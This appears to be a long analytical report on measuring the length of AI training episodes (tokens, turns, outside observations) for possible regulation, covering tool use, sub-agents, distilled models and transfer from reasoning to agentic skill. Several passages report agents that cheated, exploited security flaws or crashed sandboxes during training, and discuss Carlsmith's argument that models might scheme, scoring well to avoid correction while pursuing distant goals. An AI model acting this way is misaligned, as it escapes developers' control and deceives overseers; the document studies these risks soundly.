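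An agentic episode can include many outside observations and still be too short for a token threshold to catch. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained an agent to fix real software with up to 40 tool calls and a limit of 6,000 tokens. The agent solved 22% of its test tasks with these limits, compared with 3% when it had 10 calls and 3,000 tokens. Ren and colleagues examined 2,048 search-agent episodes containing 16,323 turns, an average of about eight per episode. If every turn except the last returned an outside observation, the average episode had about seven.

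### A long proof and a three-search question

Suppose a model has to prove a difficult inequality. It uses 9,000 tokens trying small cases and 14,000 on a proof by induction that fails. It then uses 22,000 on a different approach, 11,000 checking the result and 4,000 writing out the finished proof. Although the model changes approach several times, it generates every token after the prompt itself.

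In a second episode, the model has to find out who was president of Finland when the architect of the Sydney Opera House won the Pritzker Prize. It writes 60 tokens to search for the architect, and the software returns 900 tokens of results that name Jørn Utzon. It writes 70 tokens to search for his prize and gets back 1,100 tokens, which give the year as 2003. It writes 50 tokens for a third search and gets back 800, which include a list of Finnish presidents. The model then writes a 120-token answer naming Tarja Halonen.

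| | Long proof | Three-search question |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the model | 60,000 | 300 |
| Tokens from outside, after the prompt | 0 | 2,800 |
| Horizon, if each token is an action | 60,000 | 300 |
| Horizon, if each turn is an action | 1 | 4 |
| Outside observations | 0 | 3 |

The proof has by far the longer horizon in tokens, and the search question has the longer one in turns. The count in the last row doesn't depend on which measure a researcher prefers. It would also stay the same if the proof took 600,000 tokens, so a rule based on this count would let developers train models on longer mathematical reasoning.

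### Whether checking one's own work is feedback

Someone could object that a chain of thought contains feedback too. A model that finds an error in its proof changes course, much as a search agent does when a web page contradicts its guess. The result of a check can also be new to the model in the ordinary sense that the model could not have given it before doing the work. If training rewards the model for responding well to its own checks, it might seem arbitrary to count only feedback from outside.

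Hanna and Corrado give this objection a formal basis. They extend the Markov decision process with "thought states" and "thought actions", which change how the model will behave without changing anything outside it. In one example, an agent has to reach the end of a row of ten positions. It always walks away from the goal in one thought state and walks towards it in the other. After one round of training, the agent had learned to change its thought state and then walk to the goal. The reward had reinforced a purely internal step because of what that step led to, just as it might reinforce a useful search.

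But checking its own work cannot give the model new information about the world. A chain of thought, c, depends only on the prompt x, the model's parameters θ, and the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens. Let W be some fact about the world, such as where the apple is. The random numbers have nothing to do with the apple, so:

P(W | x, θ, c) = P(W | x, θ)

The equation means that someone who could already draw every conclusion from the prompt and the parameters would learn nothing more about the apple by reading the chain of thought. Thinking can help the model use the information it already has, perhaps by reminding it that people often keep apples in the fridge, but the model has to look to find out whether this kitchen's fridge contains one. The equation can fail when the model makes an observation, because the observation depends on W itself.

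Hanna and Corrado also prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action if thinking delays the reward and γ is below 1. Taking k thought actions first multiplies the value by γᵏ, and an agent that already knows the best move gains nothing in return. Thinking makes up for an imperfect policy, but even a perfect player may have to open several cupboards to find the apple, because it needs observations to learn where the apple is.

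Ren and colleagues' search agent provides some evidence that observations matter more during an episode as well. They trained a critic, a model that estimates the expected reward at each token. In a typical episode, 89.5% of the variation in its estimates was between turns rather than within them. This fits the idea that search results changed the agent's prospects more than its own writing did. However, each turn also contains a new decision by the agent, which could account for part of the difference. This result comes from one training run, and a long attempt at a hard proof might show large changes within a single turn.

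Thinking also doesn't change the outside world. Hanna and Corrado make this part of their definition, though they note that it suits text generation and board games better than driving, where the road changes while the driver thinks. In single-turn reasoning, the response affects nothing outside the model until it is finished. If the grading software then carried out the answer as an order to buy shares, the episode would affect the world even though the model received no outside observations. A regulator would therefore have to check what the grader does with the answer.

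The count also doesn't measure how much an action changes. Wang and Ammanabrolu print a transcript in which an agent writes a new file and the computer returns only a message that the command ran successfully and produced no output. That message counts as one observation, and so would a page of search results returned to an agent that had changed nothing.

The reply to the objection is weakest when the model could have worked out the observation for itself. In Sokoban, the rules determine where each box ends up, so a model that reasoned well enough would not need to see the new position. In Frozen Lake, another game in *RAGEN*, moves have random results, so the model has to look to find out where it has landed. The count treats the two games alike. It would also include a calculator's output as an outside observation, although a mathematics model could get the same result through careful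 arithmetic.

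## Mixed cases: tools in mathematics, divided reasoning and merged models

Giving a model a calculator is enough to add outside observations to a training run that would otherwise have none. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) compares models trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 7 and 25 and a target of 53, the answer is 4 × 7 + 25. One model does the arithmetic in its own text, while another can send it to a calculator and read the result before answering. Two of the runs use the same algorithm and settings and differ mainly in whether the calculator works. Classifying runs by whether they include outside observations would put these two in different categories, even though checking arithmetic with a calculator does little to make a model an autonomous agent.

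Ordinary engineering produces many cases like this. Some are hard to classify only because nobody has settled what to count, and others because there is no sharp line between thinking and acting.

### Python in mathematics

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with access to a Python interpreter. Whenever the model finishes a piece of code, the software pauses the response, runs the code in an isolated environment, inserts the output or error message, and lets the model continue. During reinforcement learning, the average response to AIME problems shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 because short programs replaced long calculations, while the share of responses containing code rose to nearly 98%. Judged by token count, the training would have seemed to become less agentic even though the model was using its tool more often.

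*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as "agentic reinforcement learning", but its episodes are short. The limit on each response was 8,000 tokens and 10 turns at first, and 12,000 tokens and 15 turns in the last stage. Each training step involved up to 45,000 tool calls across 16,384 attempts, or at most about 2.7 calls per attempt on average. On AIME 2024, the finished model averaged about 9,300 tokens per response, compared with 14,200 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used no tools.

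More recent work shows how loosely length and tool use are connected, even in copies of the same model. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, started from a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters and trained it to imitate solutions by one of two larger models. GPT-OSS-120B tends to write many short pieces of code that build on each other, and MiniMax-M2.7 tends to write fewer, longer programs. The researchers then tested the results on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems:

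| Version of the model, with Python available | Average calls per problem | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.07 | 15,300 |
| After imitating MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.2 | 68,300 |
| After imitating GPT-OSS-120B | 29.3 | 37,200 |

A threshold of 50,000 tokens would flag the average episode of the version that used Python about once, but not the average episode of the version that used it 29 times. The first row also shows why a count of observations is more useful than a list of available tools. The original model could have used Python on every problem but hardly ever did.

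For the reinforcement learning that followed, Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 65,536 tokens and 128 calls per episode. They included each of their 4,325 problems twice, once with Python and once without. The run therefore mixed single-turn reasoning episodes with agentic ones, so its average number of observations would not be typical of either kind.

Observations also vary in how much new information they give the model. In one transcript from early in the imitation training, the model imported a library, called a tool by the wrong name, got an error and imported the library again. It repeated this loop for more than 80 calls. Every reply would count as an outside observation, although the later ones contained nothing new.

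The opposite happened when the researchers trained the model only on solutions that used Python and then took the sandbox away. It kept writing programs and made up their output. In one case it repeated a line of code over 1,500 times until it reached the 81,920-token limit. Parts of that transcript look like an agentic episode, but the model wrote every token after the prompt, so it received no outside observations.

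Real Python output is harder to classify. Cheng and colleagues found that their larger model used code more often to explore, for example by working out small cases and looking for a pattern, than to do precise arithmetic. The model may not predict the results, but a good enough reasoner could have, as with the moves in Sokoban. This training also doesn't necessarily make a model better with other tools. Shang and colleagues' model scored 63.1% on BFCL v3, a general test of tool use, before its reinforcement learning and 60.8% after it.

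### Proofs checked by Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In the formal mathematics tests in *DeepSeek-V4*, the model could make up to 500 tool calls to the Lean compiler and a search engine for tactics, the commands that make up a proof. DeepSeek's software and web agents were also limited to 500 steps in testing, so by this measure theorem proving looks as agentic as web browsing.

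Suppose the model submits 300 versions of a proof, and Lean returns an average of 200 tokens of error messages for each one. The episode then has 300 outside observations and 60,000 tokens of outside text. But the messages depend only on the proof, the library of known results and Lean's rules. They contain no information about people, companies or computers elsewhere, and a failed proof does no damage.

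This holds only while the environment is closed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes agents that tried to cheat or crashed their environments during reinforcement learning. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and some got answers from servers that supply software packages. Those agents had wider powers than a theorem prover needs, but a Lean compiler also runs on a computer that could be exploited. Keeping the environment closed depends on how well the developers built the sandbox, which neither tokens nor observations measure.

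A training recipe can also use Lean without having a mathematical environment. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to fix software and carry out tasks in a computer's terminal. It uses Lean, Python code and a language model as judge to check whether each stage of the agent's work met its conditions, and the results feed into the reward. The agent's outside observations come from the terminal. If a model writes a whole proof in one response and Lean only grades it, the episode has no outside observations.

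### Code that runs during or after the episode

Programming has the same division between tool and grader. To estimate how DeepSeek-V4 would rank in the Codeforces programming contests, its developers generated 32 solutions to each problem. They drew ten at random, in random order, and scored them like a contestant's successive submissions, with a penalty for failed attempts. Each solution came from a separate response, and the model saw no verdicts or other outside observations, although the resulting record looks like that of a competitor who keeps trying after each failure. DeepSeek's software agents, by contrast, ran commands and read the results before deciding what to do next.

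The same tests can lead to different numbers of observations. Suppose a model reasons for 20,000 tokens and writes a program that fails the third test. If the software only converts the failure into a reward, the episode ends with zero observations. If it shows the failure to the model and accepts a second program, there is one observation. The error message might add only 50 tokens, so the two episodes would have similar token counts unless the model thought for a long time about its correction.

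The important difference is when the test result reaches the model. In the first version, the failure affects only how the model answers later problems, after training has adjusted its parameters. In the second, the model can also use the failure to change its answer to the current problem. A training prompt that already contains a failed program and its error message is a less clear case. The model responds to real feedback, but it receives no observations after the prompt because that feedback arrived before the episode began.

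### Scripts that carry out many operations

A tool can carry out any number of operations before returning a single observation. In a transcript from Shang and colleagues, the model has to count the ways to colour a grid of nine squares with three colours under certain conditions. It writes a short program that checks all 19,683 possible colourings, and Python returns one line with the answer, 24. Checking the colourings one at a time in a chain of thought would have taken hundreds of thousands of tokens.

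With other tools, a script can change things as well as calculate. DeepSeek's own harness has a Standard mode, in which the model starts with 26 tools that it calls directly, and a PTC mode, in which it writes programs that use 24 underlying tools. To change the same setting in 200 files, an agent in Standard mode might make 200 calls and receive 200 confirmations, while in PTC mode it could write one program and get back a one-line summary. PTC mode would produce one observation instead of 200 and use far fewer tokens, but the files would end up the same.

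*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes reinforcement learning that combined Standard and PTC modes with other companies' harnesses, so episodes from the same training could have very different counts for similar work. The finished model performs about equally well in both modes. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it solved 70.5% of the tasks in Standard mode and 67.6% in PTC mode. On a test of terminal work, it scored 85.8% in both.

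Counting the operations inside each program would correct the figure for the 200 files, but it would also make the colouring problem an episode of 19,683 operations. Osogami's proposal to count actions with tangible effects on the environment works better here, since it gives 200 for the files and at most one for the colourings. Someone would still have to judge which operations have tangible effects.

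Scripts can also respond to results. A script might switch to a second server if the first fails, without reporting the failure to the model, because the model included that branch when it wrote the script. As a script gains more such branches, it gradually becomes less like a fixed list of instructions and more like an agent.

### Reasoning divided into segments

A long chain of thought may exceed a model's context or require too much compute to process there. The software can then stop the model, keep a summary or the last part of its reasoning, and continue in a fresh context. Engineers call the summarising step compaction.

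Suppose a model writes an 80,000-token proof in ten segments of 8,000 tokens, each ending with a 500-token summary for the next. No context is much longer than 8,500 tokens, so dividing the proof shortens the context by a factor of more than nine. It doesn't change the number of tokens written, which is still 80,000, or the number of outside observations, which is still zero because the model wrote the summaries itself.

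It is easy to miscount observations in the training records. A summary carried into a new segment is part of that segment's prompt, so the training mask may mark it as outside text. An inspector who joined the ten segments and counted every change from model text to other text would then find nine observations instead of zero.

Asynchronous training can cause the same kind of error. In the system described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a long response may begin under one version of the model and finish under a later one. Training excludes tokens from versions that are too far out of date, even though the model wrote those too. The inspector needs to know who wrote each token, and can't infer that from whether the token was used in training.

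Summaries written by a second model count as outside observations under the usual definition. This makes some sense because the second model may add information of its own. But a plain summary of the first model's reasoning adds much less new information than a web page would.

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that divides reasoning much further. An Advisor agent assigns experiments to several Worker agents. Every round of assignments and every trial starts a new session, and no agent remembers its earlier ones. The surrounding software stores the candidate programs and their scores, and uses them to write the next prompts. The researchers used existing models without training them, but a developer who trained a model this way would face the same accounting problem.

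A Worker's prompt includes the score and any error diagnostics from its previous trial. An inspector who treated each session as an episode and counted only what arrived after the prompt would leave these out. Over the whole run, however, each score is an outside observation, because it gives the system information about how a program performed and affects what happens next.

Zhang and colleagues measure the length of a run in cumulative tokens, meaning all input and output tokens across all sessions, and allow up to one billion. This deals with the division into sessions, but it also counts the same text again each time a model rereads it. If every call adds m tokens to a conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation at each call, then n calls process:

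m + 2m + … + nm = m × n(n + 1) / 2

If each of 100 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript contains 100,000 tokens but the cumulative total is 5.05 million. A system that keeps its contexts short can therefore do the same work with a much smaller total. When Zhang and colleagues tested their system on speeding up a piece of low-level code, it matched the best competing system's final result with 93% fewer tokens.

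A large cumulative token count may also involve little activity, because it measures how much text the models processed rather than how much they did. The researchers ran a competing system on another code optimisation task, and it made its last improvement after 231 million tokens. It went on to use a billion tokens, but 98% of its final 1,500 sessions included no tool calls.

### Teams of sub-agents

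Work can also be divided between agents that run at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes an Agent Team mode in which a lead agent creates teammates, gives them tasks and combines their work. A teammate can start with or without a copy of the lead's history. All the agents edit the same files and can message each other.

Suppose the lead writes a plan of 5,000 tokens, four teammates write 40,000 tokens each in parallel, and the lead spends another 5,000 combining the results. The episode then has at least three lengths:

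| Measure | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Most written by any one agent | 40,000 |
| Critical path | 50,000 |
| Written by all agents together | 170,000 |

The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each step must wait for the previous one. If the teammates worked one after another, the critical path would grow to 170,000 tokens, and the other two figures would stay the same.

DeepSeek uses the critical path in training. The reward combines task success with a bonus for delegating and communicating, minus a penalty that grows with the path's length. The developers measure that length in time, estimated from token counts and tool running times. Training therefore favours teams that finish sooner, even if the agents write more in total. In early tests on a set of programming tasks called ProgramBench, teams scored 30.0% with an eight-hour deadline, compared with 20.4% for single agents.

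A limit in hours would also depend heavily on team size. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of Workers in their system from 1 to 15, runs finished about seven times faster.

Messages between agents make observations harder to count. Suppose a teammate runs a test and tells the lead that it failed. The message comes from another copy of the model being trained, so a literal reading of the definition would not count it as outside text, even though the lead learns something about the files that it could not otherwise have known. But counting both the test result and the message would count one fact twice.

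Treating the whole team as one system avoids this. The test result then counts once, when it reaches the teammate, and the message counts as internal. Several copies of a model that only exchanged drafts of a proof would have zero outside observations, just like one model revising its own draft. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar process in its most compute-intensive method for formal mathematics. The model writes solutions in ordinary language and filters them by checking its own work before an agent turns the best ones into Lean proofs.

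### Models with many teachers

All of these counts assume that a model comes from one training run, but DeepSeek's final models come from many. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first trains separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each with its own reinforcement learning. It then combines more than ten of them through on-policy distillation. A student model writes its own responses, and the training brings its probabilities for each next token closer to those of the teachers. The student minimises:

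L = Σᵢ wᵢ × D(student ‖ teacher i)

Here D measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of teacher i, and wᵢ is the weight the developers give that teacher. The student learns from this comparison at every token and needs no reward for a correct answer. If an episode runs from a prompt to a reward, as it does in reinforcement learning, the student's training may not contain any episodes. Its skills may still come from teachers whose episodes included many outside observations.

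*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* was distilled from more than 40 teacher models, which came from different stages of the company's development work and in some cases had different architectures. The developers could change which teachers were active during distillation. Earlier, they had also merged models by combining saved parameters from several reinforcement learning runs and starting the next run from the result.

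A declaration for one run could therefore be accurate and still give little information about how the model was trained. Suppose 30 teachers trained without outside observations, while 10 trained on episodes that averaged 100 observations. The average across teachers is 25, which matches none of them. If most of the student's own responses during distillation were answers to mathematics problems, its average might be 3. Token counts have the same problem, since a student's responses may be much shorter or longer than those its teachers learned from.

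A fuller account would give separate figures for each run and show where one model learned from another or inherited its parameters. It still wouldn't show how much each earlier model contributed to the final model's abilities. The weights in the distillation formula show how strongly the developers pushed the student towards each teacher, but the student may already have had some of the same skills.

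### Unclear units and real continua

Graded code, divided reasoning, sub-agents and merged models mainly need a clearer definition of the unit being measured. For graded code, an inspector has to establish whether the model received a test result before giving its final answer. For divided reasoning, the unit would be the whole attempt across all its contexts, and for sub-agents, the whole team. For a merged model, the inspector needs figures for every run that contributed to it. Collecting them may be laborious, but each run has a definite number of tokens and observations.

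Mathematical tools and scripts are different because they lie on a continuum. A model can do its own arithmetic, use a calculator once, run Python 29 times, or submit hundreds of proofs to Lean. Further along, it can search a fixed library, then the live web, and finally run a script that changes other people's files. It is easy to identify when a model first receives outside text. After that, the number of observations is a poor measure of how close an episode is to autonomous action, since 300 error messages from Lean affect nobody, while one script can alter 200 files. A limit of zero observations would treat training with the Countdown calculator as agentic. Any higher limit would have to account for what the tools can reach and change.

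## Whether long reasoning training itself builds agents

A rule that counts outside observations would exempt single-turn reasoning training, however long the responses become, because that training involves none. The argument for the exemption is that limits on training episodes exist to prevent systems that plan far ahead and act on those plans in the world, and that single-turn training does not produce such systems. The model never acts and then sees what happened, so it gets no practice at planning and acting in this way.

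Every part of this argument is open to doubt. A model can improve at a task it never practises if its training strengthens skills that the task also uses. It can also practise long-term planning by writing plans for a grader to score, without carrying them out. The worry about long horizons concerns a model's goals as well as its skills, so long reasoning could matter even if it taught a model nothing about acting.

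### Fixing bugs in a single response

Software engineering is good for testing whether skills transfer, because developers can set the same job as a single-turn problem or as an agentic task. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, and a repair counts as successful if the project's tests pass afterwards. A model can work as an agent, looking through the files, running the program and revising its repair. Or a fixed pipeline can split the job into questions, such as which files to change and how to change them, and the model answers each in one response.

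*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to write repairs, without ever running the code. The prompt contained a bug report and the full text of the relevant files. An edit in the wrong format earned −1, and any other edit earned between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text matched the repair that human developers had accepted.

The researchers then gave several models the right files for each bug and asked for a repair:

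| Model | Edits in the correct format | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, one attempt | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Original Llama, majority vote of 20 attempts | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Trained by imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original model may come from learning the format. When the original model formatted a single attempt correctly, the repair worked 44% of the time, compared with 36% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. This doesn't mean that training made repairs worse, because the original model probably got the format right mostly on easier bugs. The comparison with imitation is fairer because both models almost always got the format right, and the model trained by reinforcement learning did about five points better.

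The training also helped with tasks it did not include. Accuracy at predicting a program's output rose from 61.9% to 75.5%. Accuracy on the MATH dataset rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, although most of that gain disappears if the grader also accepts answers in another common format. In a full pipeline that generated 500 candidate repairs per bug and ran tests to choose among them, the model fixed 41.0% of the bugs.

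All of these tasks call for single responses, so the results show that training on one kind of reasoning improves other kinds, but not that it produces a better agent. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation because a fixed pipeline keeps the model from learning through feedback. They planned to add agentic training.

### Turning a reasoning model into an agent

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, tested the transfer to agents directly. They began with Qwen2.5-72B, a model trained only to predict text, and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens of bug reports, code changes and related material. They then trained it to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought about finding and fixing bugs. Finally, they used single-turn reinforcement learning to train it to write repairs and tests, with a reward of 1 or 0 depending on the result of running them. Its responses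 grew longer as its success rate rose, much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's had in mathematics.

The researchers turned Kimi-Dev into an agent by training it to imitate 5,016 recorded episodes in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, worked on software with tools. The agent could take up to 100 turns and fixed 48.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same recordings fixed 40.2%. Kimi-Dev never went through agentic reinforcement learning, so a limit on episodes in that kind of training would not have affected it.

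Yang and colleagues also turned earlier versions of the model into agents, using different numbers of recordings. The original Qwen model reached its best score with all 5,016 recordings, or about 400 million tokens. The fully trained model matched that score with 100, or about 8 million tokens, so the earlier training cut the agentic data needed by a factor of about 50.

That figure overstates how much single-turn reasoning contributed. The 150 billion tokens included simulated sessions in which an agent opened, searched and edited files, although no code ran. The researchers trained on these sessions, about 10 billion tokens, four times, so they made up roughly a quarter of this stage. The model learned to predict the contents of the files as well as the agent's commands. It had therefore seen a great deal of agentic behavior before the long reasoning training began.

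Comparing the model just after this stage with the finished one gives a better estimate, because the training in between consisted of single responses. The earlier version did worse with very few recordings but roughly caught up with 200. Without any recordings, the version that had also gone through reinforcement learning was a worse agent than the one that had only imitated DeepSeek-R1, though this disadvantage disappeared after it had seen some examples of acting. Yang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning had tied the model too closely to the format of its single-turn tasks.

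### Longer work and better first attempts

The finding most relevant to episode limits is that versions of the model with more prior training kept benefiting from extra turns for longer. After imitating all 5,016 recordings, the agent based on the original Qwen model gained little from more than about 50 turns. The figure was about 60 for the version trained on the 150 billion tokens and about 70 for the version that had also imitated long reasoning. The version trained further with reinforcement learning was still improving beyond 70 turns. Yang and colleagues suggest that habits of reflection from long chains of thought carry over to long interactions. If so, training on long single responses can produce agents that work productively for longer.

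Most of the extra bugs that the finished agent fixed did not depend on longer work, however. The researchers used another model to identify the point at which each agent had completed its first repair but had not yet tested it. They counted how many of these repairs would have succeeded, over three runs of the 500 bugs:

| Starting model | Fixed by the first repair | Additional bugs fixed by the end | Total |
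|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 484 | 94 | 578 |
| After all single-turn training | 605 | 113 | 718 |

Of the 140 additional successes, 121 came from better first repairs and 19 from later work. This split is rough, because the later work includes writing tests as well as reconsidering the repair. Still, it suggests that the training mainly improved the skill it practised, writing a good repair in one attempt, and that the agent could then use that skill.

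One bug shows why that skill was not always enough. In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, certain objects had acquired an attribute they should not have had. Kimi-Dev tried to fix this 40 times in the single-response pipeline and never chose the right file. As an agent, it made a first repair, ran a script and saw that the attribute was still there. It then wrote another script to inspect the classes the object inherited from, and found the one causing the problem. The agents based on earlier versions also learned that their first repairs had failed, but none of them found the cause. The fully trained agent succeeded because it could reason well about what it observed.

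### Thinking longer while acting

DeepSeek's tests of its V4-Pro model address a related question, which is how much longer reasoning helps a model that already knows how to act. In these tests, the model used tools either without a chain of thought or with high or maximum reasoning effort:

| Test | No thinking | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
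| SWE-Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.1% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| MCPAtlas (using many different tools) | 69.4% | 74.2% | 73.6% |
| Toolathlon (using many different tools) | 46.3% | 49.0% | 51.8% |

Going from no thinking to maximum effort added between 3 and 9 points, compared with more than 60 on the HMMT mathematics tournament. An agent can find out whether a program works by running it, so it depends less on working everything out in advance. Long reasoning still helps on some tasks. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the smaller V4-Flash improved from 53.5% at high effort to 73.2% at maximum effort.

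These scores measure how much reasoning at length helps during use. They don't show how much long reasoning training contributed to the skills of the model that answers without thinking, because some of those skills may come from specialist teachers that had learned to reason at length.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* makes the stronger claim that the control over effort its model learned on single responses carries over to long agentic episodes, where it determines how much the agent explores and checks. Raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 added about eight points to its scores on two agent tests, bringing them to 74.2% on DeepSWE and 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If the control does carry over, a developer could make an agent work longer by training it only on single responses.

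But the report undermines this inference. DeepSeek applied the effort setting to both single-turn reasoning and agentic tasks during training, so the agent could have learned how to respond to the setting from the agentic tasks. To show transfer, DeepSeek would have had to train the setting on single responses alone and then test it on agents.

The same report contains some evidence that practice at acting matters a great deal. It compares V4.1-Flash with the larger V4-Pro, both at maximum effort:

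| Test | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions only | 42.7% | 39.1% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 3348 | 3471 |
| DeepSWE | 62.7% | 74.2% |
| AutomationBench (office tasks) | 43.2% | 54.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 11.8% | 30.0% |

The two models are similar at answering questions in a single response, but V4.1-Flash is much better at agentic tasks. DeepSeek used standard training algorithms for both and attributes essentially all of the gains from V4.1-Flash's later training to better tasks and environments, many of them agentic. The models also differ in design and training text, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, if long reasoning supplied nearly all of an agent's ability, two models that reason about equally well should not differ this much on agentic tasks.

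In a controlled experiment, researchers would start from a model that had seen no simulated agent sessions and train several copies with the same amount of computation. One would train only on single responses, another only on agentic episodes, and another on a mixture. The researchers would then test each copy as an agent, immediately and after it had imitated the same small set of recordings. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues included a copy trained with agentic reinforcement learning, so their results can't show how much of that method's benefit single-turn training could provide.

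### Whether reasoning is a form of planning

Skill at fixing bugs is only part of what worries people about agents. Cohen and colleagues' proposals are about long-term planning. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning cannot provide such planning. If they are right, long reasoning training would be much less of a concern.

In one model, a reasoning agent scores each available action by how promising it looks (û) and always takes the highest-scoring action. Suppose action *a* scores 0.9 but leads to a dead end, while action *b* scores 0.4 but leads to a state where the next step earns a reward of M. The agent chooses *a* and gets nothing. M can be any size, so the agent's loss has no upper limit.

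Keeping several options open doesn't solve the problem. Beam search keeps the B most promising partial routes at each step, but B + 1 attractive dead ends are enough to push out the one good route. An agent that looked one step past the immediate move would find the reward in these examples. Looking a fixed distance ahead has limits too. If an episode lasts H steps, no single reward exceeds R, and the agent considers only the rewards of the next k steps, then in the worst case it loses at least:

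R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. In an episode of 101 steps, an agent that looks 4 steps ahead could miss 20 maximum-size rewards, because each lies just beyond the steps it considers.

Wang and colleagues tested this with questions about a network of facts. The agent starts from something named in the question and follows links until it reaches an answer. The part of the network it searches always contains a route to the answer. The researchers identified traps, first moves that look good but lead away from the answer. They also built a planner called FLARE, which simulates possible routes three steps ahead and has a language model score each route as a whole. FLARE then takes only the next step before planning again.

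| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The first move had a large effect. When the researchers forced every method to start correctly, the differences in performance disappeared, and all of the methods failed when forced into a trap. On the dataset with the most complex questions, choosing the best-looking next step averaged 59.8% accuracy across several models, while FLARE averaged 71.8%.

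The theorems are sound, but they apply to long chains of thought only if those chains work the way the paper models reasoning. A model can look ahead within its chain of thought, writing that opening the fridge would probably reveal the apple and considering what to do if it doesn't, before it chooses an action. It can also follow an approach for thousands of tokens, find that it fails and try another, losing only the tokens it used. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do this in mathematics. The tests on the network of facts mainly used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which did not have this kind of long reasoning training, and most of the questions needed only a few steps.

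One of the paper's own comparisons also weakens its case. In the household game ALFWorld, a standard agent completed 61.3% of its tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent that was trained with reinforcement learning and thought before acting reached 77.4%, a difference from FLARE of less than one task out of 200. Wang and colleagues credit the trained agent with partial lookahead, and so concede that training can teach a model some planning. The comparison doesn't show whether single-turn training would have been enough.

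Even if this view of reasoning is right, it gives little reason to think that exempting reasoning training from episode-length limits is safe. FLARE is software that runs around a model and requires no further training. A developer could train a model only on single responses, then add a planner like FLARE to get an agent that looks ahead.

### Skills and goals

An agent can be skilled at long tasks without caring about anything beyond its current task. An agent that works through 100 turns to fix a bug and then stops is persistent, but it need not have a goal that extends into next year. The danger that Cohen and colleagues describe comes from an agent that cares about distant results and deceives people to secure them.

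The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how training might produce such goals in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well during training to gain power later. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training actively pushes a model to care about results. Suppose a customer service model earns its reward at the end of each conversation. If it accepts a lower reward today to make a customer happier next week, training pushes against that choice, so the episode ends with the conversation.

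Goals may still extend beyond that point. A model might learn to value satisfied customers in general, because the training set no time limit. Training would correct this only when the broader goal lowered scores. A model that understood its situation could score well in order to avoid correction and pursue its goal later, and training would then not remove the goal.

Carlsmith argues that training on tasks with many sequential steps may favour longer-term goals. A model trained to give up something now for a reward a hundred steps later must learn to be guided by distant results, and would then need a smaller change to start caring about results after the episode ends. The argument is plausible but speculative, and it leaves open whether the relevant steps are tokens, actions or periods of time in the world.

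### Tokens, actions and time in the world

The three measures can differ greatly, as these invented episodes show. The times for the proof and the business plan assume the model writes 50 tokens per second.

| Episode | Tokens from the model | Actions before the final answer | Duration | Basis of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 60,000 | 0 | 20 minutes | Whether the proof is correct |
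| Repairing a program | 6,000 | 50 | 20 minutes | Whether the tests pass |
| Ordering parts by email | 600 | 3 | Two weeks | Whether the parts arrive |
| Writing a ten-year business plan | 5,000 | 0 | Under 2 minutes | How profitable the plan looks |

How long a model acts in the world matters most for the scheme that Cohen and colleagues fear. A model that orders parts could learn to mislead a supplier on Monday because doing so gets a faster delivery the following week. A model that proves a theorem has nobody to mislead while it writes, and its reward depends on the finished text. Writing ten times as many tokens would not change that, as long as the grader checks only the proof.

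The number of actions also matters, because the model that repairs a program can change something with each of its 50 actions and then respond to the result. Training can reward it for actions that help it later, such as saving a file or gaining access to another folder. The model therefore practices controlling an environment, even if the episode takes only 20 minutes.

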